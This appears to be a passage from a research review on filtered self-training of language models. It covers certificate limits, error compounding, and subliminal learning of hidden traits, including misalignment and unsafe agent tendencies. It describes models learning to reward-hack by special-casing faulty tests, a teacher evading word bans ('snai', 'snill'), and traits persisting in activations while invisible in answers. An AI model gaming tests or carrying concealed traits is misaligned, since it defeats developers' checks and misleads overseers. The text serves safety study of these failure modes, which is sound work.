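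Useful guarantees are possible for groups defined in advance, if the collection of groups isn't too complex for the number of labels. The 20 regions meet these conditions as long as the developer chooses them before seeing where the errors are. Errors can still cluster in a group that nobody defined.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a related limit for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose each answer the model gives that passes the filter has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, whatever the question. A 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance on a new question, if it is valid for all distributions, must have an average length of at least 20 percentage points, however much data the developer collects. The result assumes that no exact question has a positive probability of recurring. Shorter intervals are possible if the chance of error varies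 smoothly between similar questions, but the guarantee then depends on that smoothness.

### From certified data to the tenth model

Even if every certificate is valid, and at most 2 per cent of the training examples are wrong in each of ten rounds, the tenth model's error isn't limited. The certificates cover only the training sets, not what the models learn from them.

For example, one type of question might make up 30 per cent of users' questions but only 2 per cent of the accepted set, because the filter rejects most answers to it. If all the wrong examples are of this type, the next model could learn to answer all such questions wrongly. Its error in use would then be 30 per cent, even though the certificate was correct.

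A limit on the model's error needs an assumption about learning. Let e_t be the error of the model at generation t on the questions people actually ask, and suppose that

```
e_(t+1)  ≤  L · e_t  +  0.02
```

where L is the share of the old model's error that the new one inherits. If the first model makes no errors, the same certificates give very different limits after ten rounds.

| L | Limit on the error after ten rounds |
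|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | none, as the formula exceeds 100% |

The theory supports different values of L in different settings. Yi and colleagues' contraction corresponds to L below 1 if the verifier's centre is the truth. In Kumar and colleagues' bound for gradual self-training, the corresponding factor is at least 2. The bound for image classifiers in *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) depends on the sum of the label error rates over all training steps, as it would with L = 1. None of these assumptions follows from the certificate, and checking a sample of accepted answers can't test them.

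In Gan and colleagues' second round on live websites, only 2.4 per cent of the harvested labels were wrong, but the judge's certified coverage fell by 12 percentage points. They attribute the drop to the harvest containing only failures, which the certificate doesn't prevent because it limits only the share of wrong labels. A low error rate wasn't enough in this case, and Feng and colleagues' classification example showed that it isn't always necessary.

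A developer can bound the tenth model's error by testing it directly on new questions drawn from real use. If it answers 149 questions without a mistake, its error rate is below 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If it is right about 90 per cent of the time, a sample of the same size measures its error rate to within about 5 percentage points. This test requires no assumption about learning and far fewer labels than certifying all ten training sets, but the result comes only after training.

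## Which changes in the model does a correct filter miss?

A perfect answer key ensures only that every accepted solution ends in the right answer. Training also copies the solutions' style, their reasoning, and statistical patterns that no reader would notice. If each round fits the accepted solutions exactly, those that the filter always accepts keep the same proportions relative to each other, so a model that flatters the user in a third of its correct solutions will still do so after any number of rounds. Real training can also spread such habits, because it changes how the model behaves on inputs outside the training set.

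### Traits that spread through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an extreme case called *subliminal learning*. A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) or fine-tuning gives a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls. The teacher generates data unrelated to owls, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A student that starts from the same base model trains on the remaining data and becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. A control student, trained on data from a model without the trait, doesn't change in this way.

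Cloud and colleagues used number sequences, computer code and written-out reasoning as training data. The traits they studied were misalignment (harmful tendencies) and preferences for particular animals. In the number experiments, the filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the sequences for bad formatting, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment with politicians. A Qwen2.5-7B student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, against 0.06 per cent for the control. In a separate check, a simple classifier could hardly tell the sequences of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones, scoring an AUROC of 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5.

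However, the effect was uneven. Student models whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and Ministral-8B hardly changed.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested data much closer to that of a self-training loop in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. Teacher models that favoured a particular animal wrote solutions to school maths problems, and the researchers removed every solution that had a wrong final answer or mentioned the animal. Across five models, training on the remaining solutions raised the probability of naming the animal by 3.3 percentage points on average, and by 13.3 points for Gemma-3-4B. In the controls, it fell by 0.2 points. Maths accuracy rose by 23 points, so the filter did what the developer wanted, but it did not stop the trait from being passed on.

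Harmful traits can spread in the same way. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained students on records of AI agents' actions after removing the unsafe ones. The remaining actions were less consequential than those of an unbiased model, so a student that copied only the visible choices would have become more cautious, but unsafe tendencies transferred anyway. This happened with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters even though the filter kept most of the data.

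### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that if teacher and student start from the same parameters θ_0, one small enough step of imitation can't move the student away from the teacher's trait. The argument is short when the student minimizes squared error. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait by taking a small step εv, where v = −∇L(θ_0) is the direction that reduces its loss L on the trait fastest. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters, on the student's training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about εJv. A student that takes one gradient step of size η towards those outputs moves by

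```
Δ  =  ηε · JᵀJv
```

and to first order, its own loss on the trait changes by

```
∇L · Δ  =  −v · Δ  =  −ηε · ‖Jv‖²  ≤  0
```

A squared length can't be negative, so the trait loss can't rise, whatever the training inputs are about. The loss stays the same only if the teacher's change doesn't affect the teacher's outputs on those inputs. If the student starts from different weights, its step has no such link to v, and the loss could rise or fall.

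The theorem covers only one step. It allows any choice of questions, but it assumes that the student imitates the teacher's full output on each one. A filter that rejects some answers changes what the student imitates, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover a filtered loop.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the effect over a whole training run. Their teacher was a small network trained to classify handwritten digits, with three extra outputs that played no part in this task. A student with the same initial weights learned to match only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. It could then classify 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On average, the student's updates were almost perpendicular to the direction that would improve digit recognition, with a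 cosine of only 0.0075, but they had a component in that direction on 78 per cent of steps. When the researchers removed this component, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student still learned the extra outputs just as well.

### How much protection does a different base model give?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that giving the student a different base model from the teacher's usually weakens the transfer but doesn't rule it out. Changing the base had seemed an easy remedy because most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts at transfer between different base models failed. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number sequences, using small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. The table shows how many students named the target animal with a higher probability than every control, and the median increase among those students.

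| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| one Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

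The largest increases between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text.

Building the teacher and student on different base models gave less protection when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. In this setup, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, it transferred more strongly than it did from a teacher built on the student's own base model.

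Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Most experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Training all the weights may therefore reduce transfer, but a developer can't rely on it.

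Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appears only under the system prompt used in training. At the best rank, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with that prompt, but in only 13 per cent with an empty one. The original model mentioned them in 9 per cent.

### Stricter filters and biased judges

A developer could try to find and ban the patterns that carry a trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, repeatedly compared a teacher's outputs with those of a neutral model, banned the character that the teacher overused most at a given position, and generated new outputs. When the teacher's trait came from a system prompt, a new overused character appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format, compared with none of the 24 runs with neutral prompts.

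When Kim and Choi tried a broader ban, on all digits in the number lists of a teacher model that preferred snails, the model began to write "snail". When they banned that word, it wrote "snai", and when they banned "sna", it wrote fragments such as "snill".

The bans still reduced transfer to the student. In a test with one raven-loving teacher and one snail-loving teacher, the widest ban cut it to a quarter of its original level. Disabling a small part of the teacher's network while it wrote ordinary numbers cut transfer by half. Traits that came from fine-tuning were easier to block, because they mostly raised the probability of the first fragment of the animal's name.

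The filter can also introduce a trait, because a judge that accepts only good outputs can still pass on a preference through its choice among them. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with a hidden preference scored a student's outputs during GRPO training, and the student acquired the preference in 18 of 48 test conditions. In six of those 18, the outputs were numbers. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that preferred owls chose between nearly identical versions of the same pictures. All four models trained on its choices became more inclined towards owls, though three by only 0.5 to 1.3 points.

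### Honest solutions that teach cheating

In the next experiment, the unwanted trait was closely related to the task. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong. A program could pass every test only by making an exception for the faulty case, which they counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps.

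1. The model wrote solutions under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. It produced hacks 28 per cent of the time.
2. The researchers took ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with the help of a language-model judge and manual checks. This left 146 solutions.
3. They trained the model on these solutions without the system prompt.

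On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the system prompt in the training data, the same kind of filtering reduced hacking.

They attribute the increase to the reasoning that came before the honest programs. Half of the accepted solutions mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that a test was wrong. In one solution, the model considered adding a condition to get around the faulty tests, then wrote a correct program. Because the training examples leave out the system prompt, the model learns to have such thoughts unprompted, and it sometimes acts on them when solving new problems.

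Subliminal learning alone can't explain the result, because the data also affected other models. Training on it increased hacking in GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini already hacked often and did so less after training, but they still hacked more than when they were trained on data that kept the system prompt. The researchers confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

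Many self-training methods also generate solutions under one prompt and train on them under another, as Fithian and colleagues did to make a model's answers more varied. The hacking experiment shows that an unwanted instruction can affect the trained model too, even after a filter has removed every output that complied with it.

Filtering outcomes carefully still matters. In Countdown-Code, a test environment described by Wang (2026), models learned to manipulate their tests even when only a small fraction of the training examples contained such manipulation.

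### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A filter that only checks answers against a key also accepts solutions in which two mistakes cancel out. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* tested whether removing such solutions helps over five rounds of training. In each round, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 school maths problems, and the newest model trained on those that the filter accepted. The strictest filter required a correct answer and used a program that recalculated the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed value without explanation, and rejected impossible results such as a negative number of people.

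The model started at 80.5 per cent accuracy.

| Filter | Solutions accepted in round 1 | Accuracy after round 1 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (one random solution per problem) | 12.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| majority vote | 80% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| correct answer | 78% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| correct answer and steps | 52% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

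Checking the steps made no clear difference after one round. By round five, the model trained with this stricter filter scored 5 points higher. It also scored 5 points higher on harder competition problems that it had not trained on.

The step checks rejected 34 per cent of the solutions with correct answers, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how many had faulty reasoning. A solution passed the arithmetic check if at least 80 per cent of its calculations were right, or if the program couldn't find any to check. A wrong method with correct arithmetic could also pass. The program could also reject sound solutions, because it matched words and numbers by simple rules and could mistake two different quantities for one. In a manual audit of 100 rejected solutions, though, only 2 to 4 per cent were false rejections.

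The pass rates leave some doubt about what the checks detect. Of the solutions with correct answers, 84, 87 and 92 per cent passed the three checks individually, and 66 per cent passed all three. If failures on the checks were unrelated, 67 per cent would pass all three, which is almost exactly what was observed. If the failures came from badly flawed reasoning, the same solutions would probably fail several checks, and more than 67 per cent would pass all three. The checks may find separate, minor faults, or some of the failures may come from the program itself.

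A 2022 study by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind independently supports part of the claim. They compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step, using the same set of school maths problems. Both gave similar accuracy, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. Their best system had faulty reasoning in 3.4 per cent of its solutions with correct answers, compared with 14 per cent for the best earlier system. They did not run a loop over many rounds, so the only evidence for the growing advantage in the table is still a single paper.

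### Ten generations of a hidden trait

Most work on subliminal learning covers a single round of training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a review from August 2026, still listed whether traits persist over several rounds as a question for future research. A month later, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked a preference for owls over ten rounds. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. The filter kept only outputs made of digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those outputs, and that copy generated the sequences for the next round.

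When asked to choose an animal, the teacher with the owl preference mentioned owls in every answer. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6 per cent in the first student and 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. If each round had kept only 55.6 per cent of the previous share, as the first did, the tenth student would have mentioned owls in 0.3 per cent of its answers. The experiment can't show whether the preference eventually disappears or levels off.

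With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activations still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. Vo and colleagues then added the average difference in activations between a tenth-generation student and the original model to the original model's activations. This made the original model mention owls in 19 per cent of its answers, even with the empty prompt. A test of answers alone can therefore miss a trait that the model still has.

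The three chains were not a random sample, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the teachers for the large share of their outputs that passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly text, few of its outputs passed, and the trait died out.

These results matter for methods such as STaR, which also restart from the original model each round. Restarting discards the previous model's weights, but training on its outputs can still pass on its traits. Vo and colleagues did not test a loop that keeps training the newest model, where traits might grow instead of fading.

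### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

A penalty for moving away from the original model can reduce hidden transfer. Yanagisawa and colleagues applied one at full strength early in training and then gradually removed it. In the maths experiment, the penalty cut the average increase in the trait from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, while the gain in maths accuracy fell only from 23 to 22 points. Paraphrasing the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently.

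Kitkana and Arora tried the same penalty in their digit experiment, and it barely helped. The student still reached 49 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent without the penalty, because it learned faster as the penalty faded. Both tests covered one round. If each new model is the reference for the next, small changes that the penalty allows can add up, so a developer who runs many rounds should keep the first model as the reference.

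Adding human-written data should dilute a hidden trait, since those examples don't come from the teacher. None of these experiments tests how much it helps over several generations, and Vo and colleagues list mixing data from different sources as an open question. The evidence on switching to a different base model also covers only single rounds.

Testing each generation separately from the filter catches a change only if the developer asks the right questions. Vo and colleagues tested all ten generations, but they knew to ask about owls and which system prompt to use. Even knowing the teacher's trait doesn't tell a developer everything to test for, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a student can acquire a different trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

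*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to look for unknown traits. The suspect model generates several unrelated datasets, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. A hidden trait should change every copy by about the same amount, while useful skills should vary with the task. The method therefore looks for directions in which the average change is large compared with its variance across datasets.

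For example, suppose four datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the direction of a trait, and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 along the direction of a coding skill. The average change is six times larger for coding. But dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.4 for coding, so the trait stands out. The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see how the model's answers differ. In tests on seven kinds of data, this made the model mention the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions.

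The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also compares the copies with a base model that is assumed to be sound. If the first model in a loop already has an unwanted trait, a comparison with that model can't reveal it.
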